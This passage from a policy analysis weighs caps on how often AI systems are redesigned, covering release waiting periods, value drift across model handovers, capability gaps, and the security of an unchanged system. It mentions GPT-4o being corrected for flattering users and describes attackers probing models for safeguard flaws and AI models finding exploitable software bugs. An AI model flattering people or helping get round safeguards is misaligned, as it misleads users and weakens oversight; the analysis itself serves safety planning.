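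The post leaves open how quickly the other participants would shorten their gaps between releases if a rival broke the limit. A rival might return to releasing every four weeks just after the fifth release, when the others have reached a gap of 14 weeks. If the others shortened their gaps by two weeks at a time, their next four would be 12, 10, 8 and 6 weeks, so they would make four releases in 36 weeks while the rival made nine. Participants would probably insist on the right to return to four weeks immediately, but then a single breach, or even a suspected one, could end the arrangement.

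Public release dates give rivals only limited reassurance, because they don't show how far ahead a developer's internal models are. The staircase also does little for an owner who wants stable values over the long run. A 24-week ceiling still permits about 217 releases in a century, and if each carried a 1% risk of losing those values, they would have about an 11% chance of surviving.

### The proposed 60-to-90-day wait

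*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines five principles for American legislation on frontier AI. One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and Amodei suggests a waiting period as a promising way to set it. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

The law would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for any new frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, and a government agency could later extend the period substantially. UA.News reports that the law would include narrow exceptions for safety and compliance work. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as a trial.

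Over six generations, with a full wait after each, the waiting periods come to 84 days at 14 days each, 360 days at 60 and 540 days at 90. These totals would be the actual delay only if the developer achieved nothing during the waits, and in practice its researchers would keep working with the previous model. If the new model makes research r times as fast as the old one, then W days of work with the old model are worth W/r days with the new one, and each wait costs only

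W × (1 − 1/r)

The table gives the total delay in days over six generations, assuming that every new model brings the same speed-up.

| Waiting period | No useful work during the wait | New model doubles research speed | New model raises research speed by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 | 42 | 14 |
| 60 days | 360 | 180 | 60 |
| 90 days | 540 | 270 | 90 |

Forecasters who simulate the whole process get results of a similar size. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Lifland estimates that the 60-to-90-day rule would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. His estimates assume the rule starts in January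 2027 and covers every small improvement. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model, so they are not independent. Lifland also stresses that his medians come from wide distributions.

All these figures are well below the extra year or two that Amodei was hoping for in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that this much extra time before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to advance alignment. Under the simple formula, if each model doubled the speed of research, six waits would have to last about four months each to add a year. If each model raised the speed by 20%, every wait would have to last a full year. The AI Futures Project has suggested a lag of nine months, according to annawang.

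Even a short wait may help against value drift because it gives testers time to find a flaw before the new model writes code for its successor. The Straits Times reports that Amodei made a similar argument, saying a limited delay is enough to stop a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. In the drift formula, a waiting period mainly lowers the risk of each handover. It does little to reduce the number of handovers, because a developer could still begin training a successor the next day as long as the older model did the work.

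How much a waiting period reduces the risk depends on what testers can find before it ends. annawang would start with 10 days and possibly extend the wait to 90, because some problems take longer to appear as models become more capable. These include the behaviour of large groups of agents and the effects of long tasks or memory.

annawang would compare each version with the last model that completed its wait, so that a developer couldn't avoid the wait through a series of small improvements. She would also let the auditor approve early use of one named version in an emergency, for instance if a harmful model is already causing damage and the developer has just trained one that could counter it.

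### When larger jumps cancel the benefit

A long interval between redesigns means fewer handovers, but each successor may differ more from the system it replaces. After ten years, the old system's designers may have left and its tests may no longer suit the new design. The old system may also be too weak to help check its successor. If these problems make each handover much riskier, a cap on redesigns could leave the systems' values no safer than before.

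If AI systems are redesigned yearly, with a 1% risk of losing their values each time, the values have a 37% chance of surviving a century. Redesigning once a decade gives the same chance if each redesign carries a risk of 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. The longer interval is better only if the risk per redesign is below this break-even figure. The break-even risk for a ten-year jump would be about 1% if the yearly risk were 0.1%, and about 40% if the yearly risk were 5%.

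Whether a ten-year jump is really ten times as risky as a one-year jump depends on where the risk comes from. Some of it may attach to any handover, however small. The rest may grow with the amount of change. The next table gives the chance that values survive a century under three assumptions, all of which start from a 1% risk for a one-year jump:

- the risk stays at 1% however long the interval
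- the risk is 0.5% plus 0.5% for each year since the last redesign
- the risk is 0.9% plus 0.1% times the square of the number of years

| Interval between redesigns | Constant risk | Risk grows steadily | Risk grows with the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 3 years | 72% | 51% | 55% |
| 5 years | 82% | 54% | 50% |
| 10 years | 90% | 57% | 32% |

If the risk of each redesign grows steadily with the interval, most of the benefit comes from moving from one year to three, and extending the interval to ten years adds little. If the risk grows with the square of the interval, the best interval is about three years, and ten years is worse than yearly redesign because each redesign carries a 10.9% risk. Over a century, the risks in the squared case add up to roughly 100 × (a/d + b × d), where d is the interval in years, a is the fixed part of the risk per redesign, and b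 is the coefficient of d². This total is lowest when d = √(a/b), which here is √9 = 3.

Nobody has measured a or b for real systems, so these numbers aren't enough to justify choosing three years. But they show that a longer cap isn't automatically safer, and that an owner should have some reason to think large jumps are manageable before choosing ten years over three or five.

An owner can reduce the risk of a long jump. If its rivals keep redesigning, it could choose a design that others have already used for several years instead of the newest one. It could also run the old and new systems side by side for a year before handing over control. The first option would disappear if a cap covered the whole industry, because nobody would have tried the intermediate designs in public service.

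### Progress stored up during the interval

A related worry is that unused computing power and ideas pile up while a limit is in force, and developers then use them all at once. AI policy researchers call this an overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if someone suddenly lifts or evades the limit and progress can largely catch up with where it would have been without the limit.

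A redesign cap meets the first condition because the owner may redesign at the end of every interval. If the compute available for training doubled every year, for example, a developer could use twice as much as last time after waiting one year, and 1,024 times as much after waiting ten.

Whether progress can catch up depends on the form of the cap. Under a release interval, the developer keeps working and may have finished models ready before the permitted date. The public then gets several months of progress in one step, even though the handovers inside the company were small and frequent. If the cap sets an interval between training runs, developers accumulate untested designs as well as compute. For this reason, annawang would let developers keep training during the wait. She also expects that blocking training would encourage them to submit fewer intermediate versions for testing. Much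 less builds up under a waiting period, because research continues with a model that is only slightly older.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives some reason to think that fewer ideas would accumulate if a limit also reduced the compute available for experiments. It models the length of task that an AI system can complete, and assumes that developers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need compute. In this model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth in task length. The paper calls the assumption contestable, and its model excludes the possibility of a runaway process driven by better software alone. It also gives little reason to expect the same effect from a limit that restricts only redesigns, because the developer could still spend all its compute on experiments.

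*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends limiting research compute directly. Each company would face a hard cap on its total research and development compute, a progressive tax on what it used below the cap, and a separate limit on any single training run. The regulator could raise the caps over time, adjusting the rate as it learned more. A complete stop that began and ended too early might do no good, or even shorten the time available later, when safety work would matter most.

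Amodei would link the general pace of development to safety evidence. As NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes it, a model that reached a defined capability level could not advance or go into use until evidence showed it had specific safety properties. The advantage is that a developer could not meet this requirement just by waiting. But it depends on safety tests, which people who want a redesign cap tend to distrust. Lifland has a similar concern and prefers compute caps, because he thinks the current science of risk assessment makes contested judgments unavoidable.

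For an owner who wants a system to serve for decades, it seems sensible to combine a minimum interval between training runs with a required period of testing before the successor takes over. If the tests look bad, the old system should stay in service even after the interval ends. A limit on the size of each step would also deal with stored progress, but it could leave the owner far behind its rivals. If the owner could use only ten times as much training compute as last time, and available compute had grown 1,024-fold over the decade since, its new system would be trained with about a hundredth of the compute its rivals could use.

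## Estimating how far a capped system falls behind

How far an owner falls behind between redesigns depends mostly on how fast its rivals improve. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. According to Epoch AI, models tend to reach the top of a single benchmark within one to three years, so one benchmark can't track progress for long. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 on the index, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

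### Turning an interval into a gap

Epoch AI estimates the rate of progress by fitting a straight line through the scores of models that set a record when they came out. The record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. In another analysis, Epoch AI split the data at April 2024 and found that the rate rose from about 8 points a year to about 15.

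If rivals improve by r points a year and the owner installed the best available system T years ago, the gap is

r × T

The table gives the gap for three rates. The highest is roughly the industry's rate if all of it moved at the doubled pace METR estimated for Anthropic.

| Time since last redesign | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | 30 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 1.5 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
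| 1 year | 6 | 14 | 30 |
| 2 years | 12 | 28 | 60 |
| 5 years | 30 | 70 | 150 |
| 10 years | 60 | 140 | 300 |

These are the gaps at the end of an interval, and the average gap over the interval is half as large. At the middle rate, an owner who cautiously installs a design that others have already used for three years starts 42 points behind. Under a two-year cap, that gap would grow to 70 points before the next redesign.

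Results from November 2026 suggest that the middle column may be too low. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. Epoch AI's line was at about 168 for that date, with a 90% chance that the next record would fall between 164 and 174, so Fable 5.2 was at the top of the expected range and about five months ahead of the line. Bogaart and colleagues call this "just one data point", but the blogger Zvi reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched the score the same month.

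The index is too imprecise for short intervals. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the model 166 points, three fewer than in November. Epoch AI changed its scoring method in the meantime, and also adjusts old scores as it adds benchmarks. Three points represent about two and a half months of progress, so the index is little help in judging a 60-day waiting period.

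An owner should also look at the scores in its own field. Lee reports that Astra scored 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where the older Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Epoch AI publishes curves that convert an index value into an expected score on each benchmark. Where a curve is steep, a few points can separate a system that fails most tasks from one that passes most of them.

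### Two years without a redesign

If AI systems improve by 14 to 15 points a year, a system under a two-year cap would be 28 to 30 points behind when the two years end. For comparison, GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4 and came out 29 months later.

Past scores allow a rough check of the rule. Suppose an owner had installed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best model available, on 20 June 2024 and kept it for two years. It lost first place after 84 days. By June 2026 the best model was Claude Fable 5, with 162 points, 32 more than the owner's model and a slightly larger gap than the rule predicts.

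The owner would also have fallen behind free alternatives. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), scored 133 in December 2024, six months after the owner's system came out. By June 2026, the open-weight GLM-5.2 had scored 152, 22 points more than the owner's system.

The lag between open-weight models and the frontier has varied. GLM-5.2 reached a level that the best closed models had passed seven months earlier, while Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was about four months behind. These lags are uncertain by a couple of months, since Epoch AI's margin of error for Kimi K3 is about 2.5 points either way. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the average lag of Chinese models, which include most of the leading open-weight ones, at seven months since 2023.

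If those lags held, people could download a model as capable as Fable 5.2 between March and June 2027. An owner who had installed Fable 5.2 in November 2026 under a two-year cap would then have to wait at least 17 more months to replace it. By the end of that wait, the best free models would be 20 to 23 points ahead, and a rival with no research budget could be using a better system than the owner's.

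Even developers with no cap rarely keep the lead for long. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, but the next 17 models to lead it, through June 2026, stayed there for a median of about seven weeks. At that pace, the lead would change about 15 times during a two-year cap, although some new leaders would be ahead by less than the margin of error. OpenAI alone released seven numbered versions of GPT-5 between August 2025 and July 2026, an average of eight weeks apart.

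The gap looks larger when measured by METR's task horizon, the length of task, in terms of how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. In August 2025, Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the horizon's doubling time at about 210 days historically and 135 days for that year. Favaro and Clark's *When AI builds itself* later gave roughly four months. Over two years, these rates would multiply the horizon by 11, 42 and 64 respectively. If the owner's system could handle one-hour tasks, its rivals' systems might handle tasks of 11 to 64 hours.

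That range is wide, and the measure has become less reliable. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not support estimates above 16 hours, a level the best models had already reached. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

A small experiment gives a rough idea of how a gap between systems affects working time. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Opus 4.6 was four months older and about seven points lower on the index. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This was a pilot with a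 single task, and the same gap might matter much less in other work.

### Why the estimate fails over decades

Under a ten-year cap, a system would fall 140 points behind if progress continued at 14 points a year. Epoch AI's scores so far span about 120 points, from 54 for a small language model of April 2023 to 174 for Fable 5.2. A system 140 points above Fable 5.2 would score 314, and nobody knows what it could do. The result for the task horizon is even stranger. Doubling every four months for ten years would lengthen it from one hour to about a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years of non-stop work.

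These rates are based on a short period. Epoch AI fitted its 14-point trend to 13 models released over 21 months, and the rate had more than doubled just before that. Each benchmark may also stay useful for only one to three years, so Epoch AI would have to replace them several times during a ten-year cap, and each replacement could add a small error to the comparison between the oldest and newest systems. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested tracking perplexity instead, which measures how badly a base model predicts text. Perplexity doesn't depend on exam questions, but it leaves out whatever a developer adds in post-training.

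Progress also depends on inputs that can't grow at the same rate forever. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Ten more years at 2.5-fold would multiply it by almost 10,000, which would probably require more chips, electricity and money than anyone could supply. Better methods might make up for slower growth in computing, and recursive self-improvement might more than make up for it. The gap after ten years could therefore be far smaller or far larger than 140 points, and an owner considering such a long cap should plan for both.

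### How a gap becomes pressure to replace the system

A company that sells access to its model first faces pressure on price and quality. Anthropic sold Fable 5.2 for less than Fable 5.1 and made it up to 30% faster, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Fable 5.2 also scored 69.9% on a programming test, against 56.3% for its predecessor. A company that kept the older model would be charging customers more for slower and worse answers.

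Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology (Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). So even customers who are happy with the capped system's quality will soon find the same quality elsewhere for less. Its owner could cut costs with better chips and software, provided the cap treats those changes as updates, but rivals could run more efficient models on the same chips and software.

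Investors also pay attention to new releases. Hindustan Times wrote that Fable 5.2 gave Anthropic the momentum it would have hoped for before its stock-market listing that month. If Anthropic had last redesigned its model two years earlier, it would have gone to investors with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scores 134, while OpenAI was selling a model that scores 169. Some researchers would probably have left by then to work on newer systems. Those who stayed would have been using an old model in their research, which would make catching up harder.

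A gap can also weaken an owner in negotiations. A developer at the frontier can offer to slow down if its rivals do the same, but one two years behind has much less to offer. A government's main concern is how its system compares with those of other governments. Its generals may accept an old system for payroll or maintenance but not for planning operations against an opponent with a newer one, especially if the opponent can also use the newer system to attack the older one.

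An owner that buys its system from a developer may lose access to it before the cap ends. For example, Anthropic could retire Fable 5.2 one year into a two-year cap that began on the model's release date. A ministry that wanted to keep the model for the full two years would need a contract that guaranteed access for that long, or its own copy of the parameters.

### Why owners keep old systems anyway

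Most work doesn't need the best model. Zvi judges in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that for most purposes Fable 5.2 is not noticeably better than Claude Opus 5.5, an earlier and smaller model, and reports that Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 as the default for most tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 isn't worth its price for many tasks. They designed their benchmark around the fields where frontier models matter most and deliberately left out government. That is mildly encouraging for a ministry considering a cap, though running a power grid may be more demanding than most government work.

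A newer model can also be worse in everyday use. In *AI #197*, Zvi found GPT-6.2 Astra intelligent but less useful than before in many ways, and kept using mostly Opus 5.5. This is one person's opinion, but it illustrates why large organisations test a new system before they adopt it. They may also have to rewrite the software around it and retrain their staff.

Some users become attached to a particular model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many people objected that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. These users preferred GPT-4o even though its last version in Epoch AI's table scores 129, about 21 points below GPT-5. Their objections only delayed the change, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Their preference is also weak evidence that GPT-4o had better values, since OpenAI once had to correct it for flattering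 people.

Benchmark gains may not translate into finished work either. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He argues that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks imply, because benchmark designers favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time in the company's own work grew much more slowly than forecast. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail, so he can't rule out faster progress there. But his criticism applies to METR's pilot, since a script's running time is very easy to measure.

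Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. If neither the old model nor the new one can do a job unaided, an owner loses less by keeping the old one. But the loss could grow quickly once a new model can do the whole job, because an owner who has to wait several more years for a redesign will be paying for people that its competitors no longer need.

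A simple calculation shows how these considerations affect the price of a cap. Let S be the cost of one replacement, including testing and retraining staff, and suppose that each additional year of age adds c to the system's yearly losses. Replacing the system every T years then costs, on average per year,

S/T + c × T/2

The average yearly cost is lowest when T = √(2S/c). If a replacement costs $8 million and c is $1 million, the owner would redesign every four years even without a cap. A two-year cap would therefore add no cost, while a ten-year cap would raise the average yearly cost from $4 million to $5.8 million. If c were $4 million, because rivals were improving faster or the work was more competitive, the owner would prefer to redesign every two years. The ten-year cap would then raise the average yearly cost from $8 million to $20.8 million.

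### If AI ability levels off

A cap meant to last for centuries would be much easier to keep if AI systems eventually stopped improving. Suppose rivals gain 14 points in the first year, 7 in the second, 3.5 in the third and so on. Their gains would never total more than 28 points, so a system installed at the start would never trail by more than that. If the owner waited five years to install its long-term system, the gap would never reach one point.

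The capped system would still need new facts, rivals might still find cheaper ways to run theirs, and attackers could keep studying it. Even a one-point gap might matter in a close military contest. But the gap in ability would no longer keep growing, and the owner could choose the interval between redesigns mainly by weighing the risks of each handover.

Progress currently shows little sign of levelling off. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR found no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop progress at Anthropic from speeding up further, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks from the published report. Faster progress might bring a plateau sooner if it uses up the available improvements more quickly.

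An owner could also mistake a pause in progress for a plateau. GPT-4 held the record for almost a year before Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, by only 0.3 points on Epoch AI's current scale. An owner might reasonably have concluded that progress was ending and set a very long interval between redesigns, but the record rose by more than 23 points over the next 17 months.

An owner could reduce this risk by tying the cap to measured progress. For example, the cap could permit a redesign once the gap reaches 28 points, but never within two years of the last one. At the current rate, the owner could redesign every two years. If progress slowed to 3 points a year, the interval would grow to about nine years without anyone having to predict a plateau. But this rule depends on the index, and an owner who wanted an early redesign would have an incentive to exaggerate the gap, so someone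 independent of the owner would have to keep the benchmarks up to date.

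## Keeping an unchanged system secure

A ministry with no competitors could put up with an old system's weaker answers, but it would still have to defend the system against attack. An unchanged system becomes less safe as attackers learn how it behaves and acquire better AI to use against it, and as the world changes from what it was in the training data. The owner can deal with some of these problems by repairing the system or limiting its powers. The remaining problems create pressure for a redesign, and therefore for exceptions to the cap on redesigns.

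### Attackers get to know the system

Anyone who can send requests to a system can try thousands of them, note which ones make it misbehave and share the results. People have repeatedly found ways around the safeguards of leading AI models. If a system never changes, an attacker who knows of a flaw can prepare slowly and wait for the worst moment, such as the coldest night of the year.

Suppose attackers have a 5% chance each year of finding a serious flaw. Over ten years, they have about a 40% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95^10). Yearly redesign would not lower that chance if every new design had its own flaws that were just as easy to find. It would shorten the average time attackers could use a flaw from about five years to about six months. But if the owner could repair the flaw within a week, attackers would have even less time, without any redesign.

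The 5% probably wouldn't stay constant, because attackers improve with practice. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, examined 700 releases of 38 widely used programs and recorded when exploitable flaws became public. The median wait for the first flaw was 110 days. In 62% of releases, the wait for the first flaw was longer than the wait between the first and the second. If new software were full of easy flaws, the first should have turned up quickly and later ones should have taken longer.

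Clark and colleagues call this early period a honeymoon and attribute it mainly to attackers' unfamiliarity with the new release. Reused code shortened it, and 77% of the first flaws also affected earlier versions. With a honeymoon of 110 days, a system redesigned every year would have this protection about 30% of the time, and a system limited to one redesign every ten years would have it about 3% of the time. The study covered flaws that became public between 1999 and 2008 and could not count any that attackers kept secret.

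### Attackers acquire better AI

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. It timed human experts on more than a third of its tasks and estimated how long they would take on the rest. It then used these times to calculate the length of task that each model would complete 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that this length had been doubling every eight months according to a November 2025 estimate, and every 4.7 months according to one from February 2026. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted.

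At those rates, the length of the tasks models can handle would grow 8-fold or 34-fold over a two-year cap. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could handle tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. That would rise to about two hours at the slower rate and nine at the faster one. The measurements are uncertain because only six tasks last eight hours or more and none lasts longer than 12. AISI also limits how much text a model can process per task, which keeps the results comparable but understates what newer models can do.

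AISI ran longer tests on two simulated company networks. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one of them in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete the attack on the other, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Two years earlier, the best models "could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks", according to AISI, quoted in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. But the simulated networks had no active defences and the attacker started with access to them, so a well-guarded power grid would be harder to attack.

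In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's tests of the model on real software. They gave it a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked it to find a flaw. They pointed separate copies of the model at different files, then had another copy check each report. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and found several dozen flaws. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years and would have let a stranger crash the machine over a network.

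Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library that researchers had tested heavily, though Carlini and colleagues think attackers would struggle to make much use of the flaw. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically to do this, and the skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, so attackers may gain from almost any progress in AI.

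These are a developer's claims about its own product. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and complains that Anthropic won't release the details behind its figures. If he is right about the other models, owners of old systems are worse off, because attackers don't need access to a restricted model.

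Restricting access to frontier models wouldn't protect an old system for long. Open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in 2026. If that gap held and a system were redesigned only once every ten years, then for more than nine of those years attackers could download models better than any that existed when its designers finished work.

### How quickly owners have to respond

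Attackers are also exploiting flaws sooner after publication. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) measures the time between when a flaw is published and when it appears on the US government's list of known exploited flaws. In 2025 the median fell from 8.5 days to 5.0, and the mean from 61.0 days to 28.5. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates the mean time to exploitation at minus seven days, meaning attackers often start before a patch exists.

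The two companies measure different things, and both sell security services. Attackers also ignore most flaws. Rapid7 confirmed that attackers used 146 newly disclosed serious flaws in 2025, equal to 0.8% of the number disclosed. Still, an enforcer that took a month to approve each repair would leave the owner exposed for much of the time when an attack was most likely. The owner therefore needs standing permission for some emergency measures, such as closing a connection.

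### The world moves away from the training data

An old system can become unsafe even if nobody attacks it. Suppose the designers of the grid system trained it on records from 2026. Over the next eight years, people buy electric cars and home batteries, and new data centres draw as much power as towns. Demand now rises and falls in ways that don't appear in the training records, so the system's forecasts get worse. It may treat a dangerous surge as normal, or cut off power in response to a harmless one.

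Attackers can also exploit an unchanged system's outdated training. A voice recording may have been good evidence of someone's identity when the system was trained but later become easy to fake. The system could use a search tool to find out that fakes are now common, but it might still give a recording too much weight when it had to decide quickly.

How quickly an unchanged system becomes outdated depends on its job. A system that checks tax forms needs new rules every year, while one that controls water pumps might work well for decades. Each month, the owner can check whether the system is outdated by running it on the previous month's events and comparing its answers with what experienced staff would have done.

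### One flaw in every copy

Copies of a system with the same parameters have the same weaknesses. If fifty regional grids run identical copies, and attackers have a 2% chance of finding a flaw that disables the system, they have a 2% chance of being able to disable all fifty. If every region had its own design with an independent 2% risk, attackers would have a 64% chance of being able to disable at least one grid, but less than a 1% chance of being able to disable five or more. On average they could disable one grid in either case, but a country can recover much more easily from a few local failures than from a national blackout.

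Redesigning a system does little to stop its copies from sharing the same weaknesses, because the owner normally replaces all the old copies with new ones that are identical to each other. Clark and colleagues suggest research into varied designs, which might even give old software "a second honeymoon" before attackers find its flaws. Running fifty designs would cost too much, but an owner might run three and act only when at least two give the same answer.

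Using three designs adds handovers, since each design needs its own successors. With redesigns every ten years and a 1% risk per handover, the probability that all three keep their values for a century is about 74%, compared with 90% for a single design. But the probability that at least two keep them is about 97%. These figures assume that the designs fail independently, but developers who train on similar text with similar methods may well produce three systems with the same flaw.

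### Software that gets safer with age

Ordinary software provides some evidence against redesigning a system to make it more secure. Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, traced 140 flaws reported in OpenBSD between 1998 and 2005. Of these, 87 had been in the code since before the study began. Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. Progress was slow, since their median lifetime was at least 2.6 years. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. Known flaws per line of code fell over time in both, but newly written code did not become reliably safer.

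Google (2024) found a similar pattern in Android, its phone operating system. If people find and fix flaws at a steady rate and add no new ones, the density of flaws after t years is

D × e^(−t/L)

where D is the density in new code and L is the average lifetime of a flaw. A study of 11 open-source projects, described in TU Darmstadt's *Paper accepted at USENIX Security '22* (2022), put L at about four years, ranging from about two for the Chromium browser to about seven for OpenSSL, an encryption library. Google calculates that five-year-old code has 3.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code using the lifetimes from that study, and 7.4 times fewer using those from Android and Chromium. With L at four years, ten-year-old code would have about 12 times fewer.

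Changing old code can create vulnerabilities. The mistake behind the FFmpeg flaw, for example, dates from 2003 but became a vulnerability only in 2010, when developers restructured the code around it.

Other studies are less encouraging. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not rule out that people keep finding flaws at a constant rate over long periods. According to Ozment and Schechter, he found no convincing decline in that rate for three of the four operating systems he examined. Ozment and Schechter chose to study OpenBSD because its developers cared unusually strongly about security. They could not measure how hard people were searching for flaws, so fewer reports might partly reflect less effort. XRDS's *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution* reports no general rise or fall in security bugs across many projects, although individual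 projects had strong trends.

Applications that developers keep changing can become less secure. SoS-VO's *Apps Gain More Security Flaws as They Get Older* reports that the security company Veracode found flaws in 32% of applications at the first scan and in nearly 70% after five years in use. Veracode also found that developers introduced more new flaws as the years went by, which fits Google's explanation.

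Windows shows that neither keeping a system for years nor replacing it is enough to make it secure. According to Clark and colleagues, people found 28 flaws in Windows XP in its first year and 119 in a year when it was about six years old. Newer versions also inherited old problems. About 61% of the flaws in Windows Vista came from earlier versions, and on the day Microsoft released Windows 7, testers found it vulnerable to several viruses written for XP.

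### How AI changes the evidence from old software

A fall in reported flaws may only mean that searchers have found most of what their current tools can detect. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was in code from 1998, the year the *Milk or Wine* data begin, so it escaped everyone whose reports those studies counted. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and current tools can find 100 of them. Its maintainers fix 90, and the program looks very safe. Then a better tool appears that can find 400 of the original 1,000, including the 90 already fixed. Attackers could find only 10 unfixed flaws with the old tools, but they can find 310 with the new one.

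Defenders can use the same tool. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software within weeks, and that verifying, disclosing and patching them had become the main difficulty. On 22 May 2026, Anthropic knew of patches for only 97 of the 1,596 flaws it had disclosed in open-source projects, according to the dashboard that Openwall (2026) quotes. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixes, or 0.8% of all findings, and calculated that 9.8% of findings had reached a maintainer.

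Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, after a difficult transition. A cap limits only when an owner may replace a system, so the owner can still use the newest models from elsewhere to search the system's software for flaws. The owner could shorten the transition by paying for enough engineers to fix the flaws those models find.

### Do trained models age like software?

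Software gets safer with age because an engineer can usually find the faulty lines, correct them and leave the rest alone. But a flaw in a trained model may depend on many parameters. Further training changes behaviour that nobody meant to change, as it did when Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran training rounds that looked harmless. Testers may struggle to tell whether retraining has removed a weakness or only taught the model to handle the examples they used.

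The OpenBSD and Android results don't carry over directly to AI models. If nobody changes a model, the number of flaws in it stays the same while the number known to attackers can only grow. If the owner retrains it repeatedly, the number of flaws could rise or fall. The results do apply to the ordinary software around the model. The owner can maintain that software for decades, and it should become safer if the owner avoids adding unnecessary features.

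The honeymoon effect seems more likely to apply to models, because it depends on how quickly attackers learn, not on how the developer built the product. But a new model may share training data and methods with its developer's previous one, much as new versions of Windows shared code. Attackers would then start with some useful knowledge.

AI could also shorten the honeymoon. If attackers using AI could learn in a week what used to take people 110 days, yearly redesign would provide this protection only about 2% of the time. Frequent redesign would then be a poor substitute for good defences, and a ten-year cap would reduce security less than we would expect from the older software data. This is still an inference from software, and it isn't enough to set the length of a cap without measuring how quickly attackers learn to exploit new models.

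### What an owner can repair without a redesign

Suppose attackers discover that the grid system accepts false readings from one make of sensor. The table shows how the owner could respond.

| Repair | In the grid system | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Surrounding software | Reject readings that conflict with those of nearby sensors | The model may misjudge other false data |
| Access limits | Require an engineer's approval before cutting power to more than 1,000 homes | Responses are slower, and smaller cuts are still possible |
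| Monitoring | Have a separate program flag unusual orders and alert staff | An attack may look normal or finish too quickly |
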